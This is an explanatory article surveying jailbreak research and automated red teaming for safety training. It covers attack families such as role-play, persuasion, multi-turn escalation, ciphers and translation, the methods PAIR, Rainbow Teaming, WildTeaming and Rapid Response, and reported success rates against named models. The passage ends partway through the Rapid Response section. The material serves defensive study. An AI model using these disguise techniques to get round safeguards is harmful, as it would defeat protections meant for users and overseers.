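# Automated discovery of disguised harmful prompts for safety training

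## How disguised requests get past safety training

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Most jailbreaks disguise a harmful request by changing its form but not its aim. A framing disguises the request with ordinary language, such as a story, a persona or a claimed profession. An encoding changes the request's characters or language, for example with a cipher, look-alike letters or a translation.

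Users found the first jailbreaks by hand soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and shared them on social media. Collecting jailbreaks by hand is slow, so researchers soon turned to automated red teaming, which uses a model or a search program to find inputs that make a system misbehave. One approach generates many disguised prompts from a few examples, then trains a model or a filter on them. Its value depends largely on how well the trained model or filter handles disguises that were not in the training set.

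### Safety fine-tuning and two reasons it fails

Developers train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text and picks up most of its abilities, including languages and file formats that nobody set out to teach it. The developers then train it to follow instructions. For safety fine-tuning, they collect harmful requests, pair each with a safe response, usually a refusal, and train the model on the pairs. Many also have people or another model compare alternative answers, then train the model towards the preferred ones. The harmful requests used in training are a small sample of those possible, so developers have to hope that the model will also refuse the rest.

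In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training often fails to stop disguised requests, one of which they called competing objectives. Developers train a single model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A prompt can bring these aims into conflict by adding harmless instructions that the model would have to break in order to refuse. They tested this on 32 harmful prompts from red-teaming by OpenAI and Anthropic. When they dictated how the answer should begin, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the prompts, compared with 6% when the opening was neutral. When they imposed style rules that left little room for a refusal, it gave harmful answers to 25%, compared with none when the rules were reversed. These differences amount to only five and eight prompts, so their sizes mean little, but their direction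 fits the explanation. They argue that a larger model would not remove the conflict, because it comes from what the training rewards.

Their other reason is mismatched generalisation, which means that a model can understand a form of input that its safety training does not cover. Pretraining text is far more varied than safety data, so there are many such forms. They tested this with Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. GPT-4 could read Base64, and it gave harmful answers to 34% of the encoded prompts. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear because it could not follow the encoded text.

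Later work supports the link between a model's ability to read a cipher and its vulnerability to harmful requests written in it. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked five models from 2024 to decipher texts and scored the results from 0 to 1. On the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.99 and Mistral Large scored 0.07. No model scored above 0.07 on Bacon's cipher, which is simple but rare. Maskey and colleagues conclude that models can decipher only what is common in pretraining text. That is probably too strong as a general rule, since they also cite attacks that use randomly generated letter mappings, which no pretraining text would contain.

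Wei and colleagues argued that guard classifiers, the separate models that check inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful, have to be about as capable as the models they protect. A guard that cannot decode Base64, for example, cannot flag a harmful request written in it.

An early study found evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. One popular role-play prompt drew harmful answers from GPT-4 on 75% of requests and from Claude on none. But an attacker who could choose among all the attacks in the study succeeded against Claude on all 32 prompts. Claude also refused a harmless control request when it was framed as role-play, which suggests that it had learned to refuse partly because of the framing itself.

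Those models are now outdated, and safeguards have since become very uneven. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts, recombined from known techniques, against four leading models to find attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. It found none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one this way. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, the estimate was less than $300 each. In November, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), also from FAR.AI, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests and on up to 99.4% under a simple attack.

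### The main attack families

An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that share one kind of disguise, and a variant is a modified version of an attack in the same family. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) lists seven families, but the simpler division into framings and encodings is enough to follow most of the training research.

Role-play asks the model to play a character or sets the request inside a story. Giarrusso and colleagues list it among the most used approaches. Persuasion adds reasons to comply, such as urgency or an appeal to authority. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) draws its persuasion techniques from psychology, communication research and marketing. Multi-turn escalation spreads the request over a conversation. The Crescendo attack, from *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), starts with a harmless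 topic and moves towards the harmful request in small steps that build on the model's own answers.

Researchers have also automated the search for framings. PAIR, the method of *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), has an attacker model repeatedly rewrite a prompt based on the target's replies. It succeeded on half of the test requests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but had less success with Llama 2 and the Claude models of the time. TAP, introduced by Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues in *Tree of Attacks* (2023), needs fewer queries because it discards weak candidates before sending them. It succeeded on more than 80% of requests with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. *AutoDAN* (2023) uses evolutionary search, in which a program repeatedly keeps the more promising prompts, recombines them and alters them. The disguises these three methods find are mostly readable prose,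 and a defender can run the same searches to collect training examples.

Translation is a form of encoding that puts the request into a language that safety training covered thinly. In 2023, Deng and colleagues got harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo on 83% of requests in Kiswahili. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tried 47 requests from the same test set on seven newer commercial models and found that translation alone mostly no longer worked. Its success rate exceeded 10% only on DeepSeek-V3, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Multi-turn conversations in Kiswahili still succeeded far more often, at 41.8% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 70.9% for DeepSeek. But the same kind of conversation in English succeeded between 52.7% and 83.6% of the time, so the escalation probably contributed more than the language.

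A cipher rewrites the request in a code, and character substitution swaps its letters for similar-looking symbols. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, notes that cipher attacks work only as far as the model can understand the cipher. Even so, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) use ciphers. Most of the 28 came from experienced red-teamers working against deployed safeguards.

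### Ordinary prompts that succeed anyway

All the families above involve deliberate attempts to get past safety training. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2025) tests prompts written without that aim. It took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, as seeds, the few examples from which a method generates many more. For each seed, a model without safety training wrote a range of answers, and a judge picked out the harmful ones. GPT-4o then wrote about 1,000 questions per seed that those answers would fit. No instruction mentioned evading a refusal, and the method never used the target model's replies to improve a question. For comparison, GPT-4o also paraphrased each seed about 1,000 times.

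A question counted only if it drew a harmful answer in at least three out of four tries. On GPT-4, at least one of the questions did so for 82% of the seeds, compared with 41% for the paraphrases. On GPT-3.5, the figures were 93% and 66%. In a separate test, GPT-4o refused all 100 seeds when asked directly, but for 89 of them at least one of the thousand questions got past its safety training.

These figures count seeds. The success rate for individual questions is much lower, averaging 3.6% on GPT-4o. It is also uncertain whether the successful questions still ask for the same thing as their seeds. Addepalli and colleagues measured similarity in meaning with an embedding model, which converts texts into vectors that can be compared. On GPT-3.5, the success rate was still close to 80% at a similarity of 0.7, but it fell as they required closer matches. Part of the effect may therefore come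 from changes in meaning, though the paraphrases alone show that wording matters.

Defences that look for odd text are less effective against natural questions. Three defences that alter or strip suspicious wording cut PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 71% to between 5% and 21%, but cut that of the natural questions only from 95% to between 82% and 88%. Addepalli and colleagues suggest adding such questions to safety training data, but they tested only the attack.

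### The loop from seeds to a trained model

Methods that train on generated attacks differ in many details but share one loop. For an example that is harmless to print, suppose a user asks a model how to get into a cinema without paying. The model refuses when the user asks plainly but answers when the request is part of a story about a penniless film critic.

1. The researchers take the critic's story as a seed, perhaps with a handful of other prompts that have worked.
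2. A generator, usually another language model, writes 200 new versions with other plots and narrators.
3. The target model replies to all 200, and a judge, a model that labels each response as a refusal, a harmful answer or something else, sorts the replies. Say it finds 110 refusals, 60 real answers, and 30 replies that wandered off into reviews of heist films. The 60 prompts that worked go forward.
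4. The researchers pair each of the 60 with a safe response, for instance a friendly refusal that mentions cheap tickets on Tuesdays.
5. They mix in harmless prompts that look similar, such as a story about an usher, with ordinary helpful answers. Without these the model may simply learn to refuse stories about cinemas.
6. They train on the mixture. They can fine-tune the model itself, or they can train a guard classifier, which needs only the labels "harmful" and "harmless" in place of written responses.
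7. They test the result on held-out attacks, which they kept out of training, and may run the loop again on whatever still gets through.

Later stages can only work with the disguises the generator produces. If it writes two hundred stories about film critics, for example, even a careful judge won't find a request written in Morse code among them.

### Measuring whether the training held

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that draw a harmful answer, as scored by a judge. Suppose testers put 20 harmful requests into 10 disguises each, for 200 attempts. If 80 attempts succeed before training and 10 after, the rate has fallen from 40% to 5%. But if those 10 successes belong to 10 different requests, an attacker who tries every disguise still gets an answer to half of the requests. Papers use the same name for both the per-attempt and the per-request figure,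 as the gap between 89% and 4% on GPT-4o illustrates.

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so testers also need to measure over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. If the model from the example refused 4 of 100 such harmless requests before training and 30 after, its over-refusal rate rose from 4% to 30%, and some of its improvement against attacks may come from a general tendency to refuse. Testers can combine both measurements in the harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on matched harmless requests in the same form.

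A low attack success rate can also mean that the model did not understand the prompt. When Wei and colleagues used a simple letter-shift cipher on GPT-4, it gave harmful answers to 16% of the prompts and refused 22%, and the other 62% of replies were unclear. They labelled the replies by hand because many were encoded or full of errors. Larger studies use a model to judge replies. Addepalli and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini after comparing several candidates' judgments with human labels on 300 examples. A judge that misses harmful answers makes a defence look stronger than it is, and in the training loop it also discards successful attacks that should have been used for training.

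How much a good score is worth depends on the distance between the test attacks and the training attacks. There are three levels of test:

- A new request in a known disguise. The penniless critic now wants to ride a tram without a ticket.
- A new variant of a known family. The critic is gone, and the prompt asks the model to play a retired ticket inspector.
- A new family. The request arrives in Morse code, and the training set held only stories and personas.

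A model can pass the tram test by learning to recognise the critic. Passing the Morse test is better evidence that the model refuses requests because of what they mean, provided that it still answers harmless questions in Morse.

*AttentionSwitch* (November 2026) presents a defence that rescales selected attention heads inside a model, and tests it on new families of attack. After training only on plain harmful requests, the defence rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding hand-written jailbreaks and machine-optimised strings to the training data raised that figure only to 96.6%. The over-refusal rate was about 10% either way. The attacks could still include a family that is rarely rejected, so judging the defence against changed encodings would require a separate rate for them.

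## Rainbow Teaming and WildTeaming: large training sets from a few seeds

Rainbow Teaming and WildTeaming, both from 2024, were early attempts to run the loop from seeds to a trained model on a large scale. They differ mainly in where the disguises come from. Rainbow Teaming uses a list of disguises that its designers wrote in advance, while WildTeaming collects them from records of what people typed into chatbots. Both teams trained versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, so their success rates are out of date, but researchers still build on their methods and data.

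### Rainbow Teaming: filling a grid

Automated searches for jailbreaks tend to find one trick that works and repeat it, but a training set needs many different tricks. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses quality-diversity search, a kind of evolutionary search that looks for a collection of good solutions that differ from one another.

Rainbow Teaming keeps a grid of prompts. One side lists ten categories of harm, such as fraud or self-harm, and the other lists ten attack styles, including role play, slang, hypotheticals and emotional manipulation. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination.

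The search does not need a collection of existing jailbreaks. A model writes the first prompts from the harm categories. The human contribution consists of the two lists and some worked examples that show the model how to apply each category and style, and these play the part of seeds. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The program picks a stored prompt at random and chooses a different cell as its destination, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
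2. A model called the mutator rewrites the prompt twice, once to fit the destination's category of harm and once to fit its attack style.
3. The program discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the original.
4. The target model answers the new prompt.
5. A judge compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the destination cell and decides which is more harmful. It repeats the comparison with the order swapped, and the majority verdict counts.
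6. If the new prompt wins, it replaces the cell's occupant.

Suppose the cell for ticket dodging and role play holds the story of the penniless film critic, and the program chooses the cell for library theft and slang as the destination. The mutator turns the story into one about walking out with library books, then rewrites it in slang. If the destination cell already holds a slang prompt about library books, only one of the two can stay there. The critic's story stays in its own cell, where the program can pick it again.

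Borrowing prompts between cells makes the search more effective. Samvelyan and colleagues found fewer successful attacks when they either wrote every prompt from scratch or changed prompts only within their own cells.

The similarity check in step 3 lowers the success rate but keeps the prompts varied. Without it, the success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B rose from 92% to 99%, but a measure of overlap between the prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The search had filled many cells with near copies of a few strong prompts.

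In one experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the comparison in step 5 with a score from Llama Guard, Meta's guard classifier. The resulting prompts did better than before when Llama Guard assessed them but worse when GPT-4 did, which suggests that the search was exploiting Llama Guard's mistakes. The search also nearly stopped improving once the scores approached their maximum. A comparison has no maximum, so a more harmful answer can always win.

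After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew harmful answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and from Llama 3-Instruct 8B. For Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, which are less guarded, the figure was 98%. When Samvelyan and colleagues tried the prompts on models other than the original target, the success rate was about half as high on average, but it varied widely. Prompts found against Llama 3 succeeded on GPT-4o 66% of the time, whereas prompts found against Mistral 7B succeeded on Llama 2 less than 1% of the time. A defender who needs training data for a fairly safe model would therefore gain little from searching for prompts against a weak one.

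### Training Llama 2 on the grid

To test the prompts as training data, Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, producing 1,500 prompts. They used 1,200 for training and held out the 300 from the last three grids. Llama 2-chat 70B wrote the safe responses.

After fine-tuning, the success rate of the held-out prompts fell from 92% to 0.3% as judged by GPT-4, and from 95% to 0.7% as judged by Llama Guard. The final rates correspond to one or two prompts out of 300. The held-out prompts came from the same 100 combinations of harm and style as the training prompts, so this is close to the easiest level of test, in which the request is new but the disguise is known.

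They then ran the whole search again on the fine-tuned model. After another 2,000 rounds, 39% of the prompts in the new grid succeeded. This rerun is a test at the second level, which covers new variants of known families. It is a demanding test of that kind because the search adapts to whatever weaknesses remain, but it still uses the same ten attack styles. The contrast between 0.3% and 39% shows how much stronger a defence can look than it is when tested on a fixed set of prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues expected more rounds of searching and training to lower the rate further, but they did not try this.

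Rainbow Teaming also tested the fine-tuned model with PAIR, whose success rate on requests from JailbreakBench fell from 14% to zero. This is weak evidence for the paper's claim of protection against unfamiliar attacks, because PAIR, like Rainbow Teaming, writes readable framings. The 14% figure also depends heavily on the judge. In what appears to be the same set of attacks on the original model, Llama Guard counted 14 successes and JailbreakBench's own classifier counted one.

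None of these tests used an encoding that was new to the model. The ten styles include misspellings and uncommon dialects, which resemble encodings, but no ciphers.

The fine-tuning had little effect on general ability. The score fell from 22.4% to 21.9% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and from 41.2% to 40.5% on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge). Scores from a model that rates helpfulness also fell slightly. However, the training set contained no harmless prompts, and Samvelyan and colleagues did not check whether the model now refused harmless requests written in the same ten styles. Some of the improvement could come from a tendency to refuse anything that looks like role play.

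Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed lists are another limitation. A disguise missing from the lists has no cell, so the search does not target it. They suggest that future versions could discover the categories automatically.

### WildTeaming: collecting tactics from chat logs

Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, collected their disguises from chatbot users. They started with LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public collections of conversations with users who had not been asked to attack the model. They took the prompts from single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. They then sent these prompts to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept the roughly 16,850 that got a harmful answer.

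They then read about 200 of these prompts and wrote down 35 tactics, each with a definition, to use as seeds. A tactic is a single device, such as claiming a good cause or adding irrelevant detail, and a typical jailbreak combines several.

GPT-4 analyzed the remaining prompts. For each one, it first stated the underlying request without the disguise. It then listed the tactics used, with an excerpt showing each, and defined any new tactics. This produced 105,438 entries, about six per prompt. Many described the same tactic under different names, so Jiang and colleagues grouped them by the similarity of their definitions. This left 5,688 clusters, about 160 per seed.

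Jiang and colleagues argue that users are a richer source of tactics than automated methods. The same analysis found only 162 clusters in prompts from PAIR, one of those methods. But they analysed only 400 PAIR prompts, compared with nearly 17,000 from users, so much of that difference may come from sample size. The number of tactics per prompt is a fairer comparison, and it shows a smaller gap, with 6.3 for users and 4.6 for PAIR.

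The selection method probably also excluded most encodings, and none of the 35 seeds is a cipher. A request in a cipher would have passed only if Tulu2-7B could read it well enough to give a harmful answer, which a model of that size usually cannot do.

### Combining tactics at random

To write a new jailbreak, the program takes a plain harmful request and draws a few tactics at random. It gives them to an attacker model, usually Mixtral 8×7B, which rewrites the request using as many of the tactics as fit together. The 500 most common clusters of tactics alone allow about 2.6 billion different sets of four. The attacker does not need the target's replies, so the same prompts can serve as training data for any model.

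Rewriting at random often goes wrong, because the new prompt may ask for something else or become so vague that it is harmless. Two filters catch many of these cases:

- The off-topic filter is a model trained to recognise whether one statement contradicts another. It compares the new prompt with the original request.
- The low-risk filter is a classifier trained on about 16,000 prompts. It rejects prompts that no longer seem harmful.

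When either filter rejects a prompt, the attacker tries again. In a small test on Vicuna 7B, the filters reduced the average number of queries needed for a successful attack from 3.6 to 2.5, while the share of requests with a successful attack stayed at 95.1%. The low-risk filter agreed with human labels on only 81% of disguised prompts, so the resulting data probably contains some harmless prompts labeled "harmful".

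WildTeaming's main advantage over earlier methods is the variety of its attacks. On GPT-4, it found a successful attack for 79.9% of 159 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, while PAIR did so for 78.6%. For variety, Jiang and colleagues measured how often a method found one, two, three, four or five clearly different attacks on the same request within 30 tries, and averaged the five success rates. A method that always finds one attack but never a second would score 20%. On Vicuna 7B, AutoDAN scored 19.4%, PAIR 59.5% and WildTeaming 88.1%. The gap was smaller on GPT-4, where PAIR scored 44.9% and WildTeaming 60.1%.

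### WildJailbreak and its four parts

Jiang and colleagues used the method to build WildJailbreak, a public dataset of about 262,000 prompts with responses. It has four parts.

| Part | Pairs | Source of the prompts | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4, across 13 categories of risk | A refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives |
| Plain harmless | 50,050 | GPT-4, imitating the wording or topics of unsafe requests | An ordinary answer |
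| Disguised harmful | 82,728 | The plain harmful prompts, rewritten with two to seven tactics | The refusal written for the plain version |
| Disguised harmless | 78,706 | The plain harmless prompts, rewritten in the same way | An ordinary answer |

The plain harmless prompts include questions such as "How do I exterminate pests in my house?", which contain an alarming word but ask for nothing dangerous. They teach the model not to refuse a harmless request just because it contains such a word.

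The disguised harmless prompts also keep the model from learning to refuse every persona or set of invented rules, as Claude v1.3 may have done with role-play. Once about half of the disguised prompts have ordinary answers, the disguise no longer predicts whether the model should refuse.

The dataset has had later users, among them the developers of Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

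### What each part contributes

For the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 on 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from each of its four parts, and 300,000 general instruction examples from which they had removed refusals. They then trained further models with some of the parts left out, and tested all the models in the same way.

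The tests for attack success used plain requests from HarmBench, 2,000 new disguised requests made by WildTeaming, and 300 prompts based on "Do Anything Now" (DAN) templates. The DAN templates are jailbreaks that users wrote by hand and shared online, and many give the model a persona without rules. Another test measured over-refusal on 250 disguised harmless prompts. All figures in the table are percentages.

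| Safety data used in training | Success of plain requests | Success of disguised requests | Success of DAN prompts | Refusals of disguised harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| All four parts | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |
| Both harmful parts | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |
| Both plain parts | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Plain harmful only | 5.0 | 58.2 | 49.3 | 2.0 |
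| Both disguised parts | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Disguised harmful only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 | 54.8 |

With all four parts, the success rate of disguised requests fell from 71.0% to 1.7%. The test requests were new, but WildTeaming disguised them with the same 500 clusters of tactics it had used for the training data. On the same test, several versions of GPT-4 gave harmful answers to between 29.5% and 38.6% of the prompts. The small Llama model was trained on prompts from the same generator, so this comparison doesn't show that it is safer than GPT-4 in general.

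The DAN prompts are a better test of new variants because other people wrote the templates. Their success rate fell less, from 66.0% to 14.0%. However, the model had probably seen similar prompts in training, since chatbot users also write persona jailbreaks and the seed tactics include them.

More varied training data gave better protection. When Jiang and colleagues used a collection of DAN prompts as the only safety data, the success rate on the DAN test fell to 27.3%, still nearly twice the rate after training on WildJailbreak. The same training hardly helped against WildTeaming's disguises, which still succeeded 68.3% of the time.

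When trained without the harmless examples, the model refused 54.4% of the disguised harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% when trained on all four parts of the data. Its attack success rate on disguised harmful requests was slightly lower, at 0.2%, so a test that used only harmful prompts would have favoured the worse model. If every failed attack counts as a refusal, the harm gap (the refusal rate on disguised harmful prompts minus the rate on disguised harmless ones) was about 97 points with all four parts and about 45 points without the harmless examples.

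Leaving out the harmless examples also made the model more vulnerable to the DAN prompts, which succeeded 36.7% of the time instead of 14.0%. The two models trained only on disguised data show the same pattern, at 44.3% without harmless examples and 16.0% with them. A model trained only on harmful examples may learn to recognise the style of WildTeaming's prompts, which would help little against jailbreaks written by others. Harmless examples in that style would force it to consider the request itself. The experiments do not test this explanation directly, but it would mean that harmless examples protect against attacks as well as over-refusal.

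**Plain and disguised data.** Training on plain examples nearly eliminated harmful answers to plain requests but reduced the success rate of disguised ones only from 71.0% to 57.5%. This is expected under mismatched generalisation, since the safety data did not cover the disguised form. Training on disguised examples carried over better, but the model still answered 20.8% of plain requests, down from 59.1%, while resisting nearly all disguised ones. A developer needs both kinds of data because neither gave enough protection against the other kind of request.

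In a separate series of runs with 150,000 general examples, Jiang and colleagues varied the amount of safety data. The first 2,000 safety examples cut the success rate of familiar disguises from 72.5% to 9.5%, and 60,000 cut it to 2.3%. The DAN prompts needed more data. Their success rate fell from 74.7% to 33.7% with 2,000 examples and to 14.3% with 60,000. Over-refusal of disguised harmless prompts also fell, from 8.8% with 2,000 examples to 3.2% with 60,000. A developer who looked only at familiar disguises might therefore stop collecting data too early.

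Adding the safety data slightly lowered scores on some tests of general ability. The score on GSM8K fell from 35.0% to 33.0%, and the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 45.0% to 42.4%. The MMLU score was almost unchanged, while scores rose on a programming test and on MT-Bench, which rates conversations. Some of these changes may be chance, since the scores also rose and fell without a clear trend as the amount of safety data changed.

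Jiang and colleagues point out that their tactics may not cover everything users do, and that prompts written by GPT-4 and Mixtral do not fully resemble those written by people. This difference may help explain why the model did worse on the DAN prompts than on its own test set.

### Learning which combinations to try

WildTeaming chooses its combinations at random, so it wastes many attempts on a model that resists most of them. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, kept WildTeaming's requests and tactics but replaced the random choice with a learned one. They count 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics, which make more than eight trillion combinations of one request with two tactics. That is too many to try, so the program has to learn from a small sample.

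It does this with a neural network that has only 2,201 weights when each attack uses one request and one tactic. The network receives each text as an embedding, so what it learns about one text carries over to others with a similar meaning. In every trial, the program draws 500 combinations at random and the network predicts how likely each is to succeed. The program picks one, the attacker model writes the prompt, the target answers, and a judge reports success or failure. The program then updates the network's weights based on the result. It never reuses a combination that has succeeded, so the network has to apply what it has learned to new ones.

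Always picking the combination with the highest prediction would soon bring back the old problem of repeating one trick. The program therefore uses a technique called Thompson sampling, which takes account of how uncertain each prediction is. For a combination x, the network gives a predicted reward μ and a variance

σ² = λ gᵀU⁻¹g

Here g records how the prediction for x would change with each of the network's weights, and U combines this information for every combination tried so far. The variance is small when the program has already tried similar combinations and large when it has not. For each candidate, the program draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then picks the candidate with the highest number. The program may pick a combination because it looks promising or because little is known about it. Higher values of the setting λ lead to more exploration.

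Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials against each of three open-weight models, using a cautious setting that explores widely and an aggressive one that concentrates on what works.

| Target | Random choice | Cautious setting | Aggressive setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

These are success rates per attempt. The aggressive setting helped most against Llama 3 70B, where random choice did worst. The network's training also carried over to other models. After training against Mistral 7B, the aggressive version succeeded in 25.4% of attempts on Llama 3 70B without further training, nearly three times the rate of random choice.

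The aggressive setting succeeds more often, but its requests are less varied. Against Llama 3 70B, it produced 4,500 successful attacks from 1,052 different requests, which were more alike than randomly chosen ones. The cautious setting produced 1,552 successes from 1,321 requests, which were about as varied as random ones. The aggressive setting narrowed its choice of requests much more than its choice of tactics, and it concentrated on medical and health topics. The cautious setting may still be better for building a training set, since the WildJailbreak experiments suggest that variety matters for resisting unfamiliar prompts.

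Zymet and colleagues did not train a model on the attacks they found, so it is unknown whether learned selection improves the defence or only speeds up the search. They also kept WildTeaming's pool of tactics, so the program can recombine existing tactics but not add new ones.

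## Rapid Response: blocking a class of jailbreaks after one example

Rainbow Teaming and WildTeaming use disguises that their designers listed or that earlier users had tried. Neither covers a disguise invented after the model's release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed repairing the defence after release. Developers would watch for new jailbreaks, have a language model write many variations of each, and retrain a guard classifier on the results. In the main experiment, one example of each attack was enough to stop nearly all later attacks of the same kind. It is much less clear how well the retrained guard coped with a changed encoding.

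### The case for adapting after release

Peng and colleagues doubt that any fixed defence will hold against persistent attackers. They point out that attackers had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release. In computer vision, a decade of work and thousands of papers on similar attacks brought little progress.

Later studies support the view that fixed guards become less effective over time. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a version of Llama Guard on 100 harmful requests. The guard blocked 72% of them in plain form, but substantially fewer when they were in Base64, in computer code or inside a template. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a classifier trained on one month of prompts eventually became ineffective because the attacks changed. The paper proposes a detector that handles gradual change by continually retraining on new prompts, and a separate monitor that looks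 for radically new attacks. The monitor was less accurate than the detector on familiar attacks.

### From one example to a thousand

Peng and colleagues generate training data with a method they call proliferation. It resembles automated red teaming, but a search such as Rainbow Teaming looks for attacks unlike those it already has, whereas proliferation keeps the disguise and changes the request. Given the story of the penniless film critic, proliferation would produce the same kind of story about dodging tram fares or sneaking into a museum. It would not use slang or Morse code unless somebody had already used them in an attack.

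The defended system is a chatbot with an input guard, Llama Guard 2, which checks each prompt before the chatbot answers. Rapid Response assumes that the developer can recognise a harmful answer only after the user has received it. This is realistic for a service that shows answers as the model writes them, because a thorough check may be too slow or too expensive to run at the same time.

Once the developer has a successful jailbreak, they give it to another model, Llama 3.1 70B, along with a different harmful request. The model summarises the jailbreak's strategy, then writes a new prompt that applies it to the new request. Peng and colleagues write the opening of the model's reply themselves so that it does not refuse. They make 1,000 attempts for each attack strategy, spread evenly over the harmful requests.

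Peng and colleagues combine the generated jailbreaks for all strategies into one training set of about 5,000 or 6,000 prompts, depending on the chatbot. They add an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat, one of the two collections of conversations that WildTeaming used. They then fine-tune the guard on this mixture for one pass. To save compute, they train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones unchanged.

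Finally, Peng and colleagues set the guard's threshold, the score above which it blocks a prompt. To rule out a general rise in refusals, they adjust the threshold until the system refuses as often on the training set as it did before.

Proliferation often fails, and Peng and colleagues report many generated prompts that do not match the intended request. One prompt written in a cipher decodes to a muddled question about secure access to a network. Another is disguised correctly but ends with a request for instructions on building an emergency warning device for a neighbourhood. They describe no filter like WildTeaming's to remove these failures, so harmless requests enter the training set with the label "harmful". These examples may teach the guard to react to the disguise itself, which helps it block a whole class of attacks but could also make it block harmless prompts in the same form.

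### Four other ways to use the examples

Peng and colleagues compared the fine-tuned guard with four other defences that use the same generated jailbreaks:

- Regex has Claude 3.5 Sonnet write text patterns that match the known attacks. The system blocks any prompt that fits one of the patterns.
- Embedding trains a simple statistical classifier on embeddings of the prompts.
- Guard Few-shot leaves the guard's weights alone. For each new prompt, it finds the five most similar known attacks and shows them to the guard as examples.
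- Defense Prompt adds a short reminder to the user's prompt before the chatbot receives it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the reminders and revises them until they stop a known attack without causing the refusal of a harmless prompt.

After one example per strategy, both the text patterns and the fine-tuned guard cut the success rate of known attacks by a factor of more than 15. The patterns did much worse when the attacks changed, as expected of a method that matches wording. The embedding classifier also lost much of its effect on changed attacks, while Guard Few-shot lost less. The fine-tuned guard did best on both known and changed attacks and caused the smallest rise in refusals of harmless prompts.

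### The six strategies in RapidResponseBench

To compare the defences, Peng and colleagues built RapidResponseBench, a public benchmark with six attack strategies. Each strategy has one version that supplies examples to the defence and a changed version that appears only in the test. The requests come from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, and the training and test sets share no requests.

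| Strategy | Version seen in training | Changed version in the test |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | An attacker model repeatedly rewrites the prompt | Also translates words, misspells sensitive ones and inserts random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in an unfinished table or computer program | Hides it in an unfinished paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | Tells the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also dictates how the answer begins |
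| Many-shot jailbreaking | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Escalates over several turns | Writes the user's messages in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols, or in Base64 |
| Cipher | Writes the request in a Caesar cipher or as ASCII codes, the numbers that computers use for characters | Writes it in Morse code |

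Every changed version belongs to a family that the guard has already seen. This includes the Morse code version, because the guard has trained on two other ciphers. The benchmark therefore leaves out the hardest test, a jailbreak from a new family.

Some changed versions are even closer to the training data than they appear in the table, because the guard trains on all the strategies together. For example, ReNeLLM's training version already uses translation, misspellings and random characters, which are the changes made to PAIR for the test.

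### What the averages mean

Peng and colleagues tested the defences with GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B as the chatbots. With one observed example per strategy, the fine-tuned guard reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on known versions of the strategies and 93.6% on changed versions.

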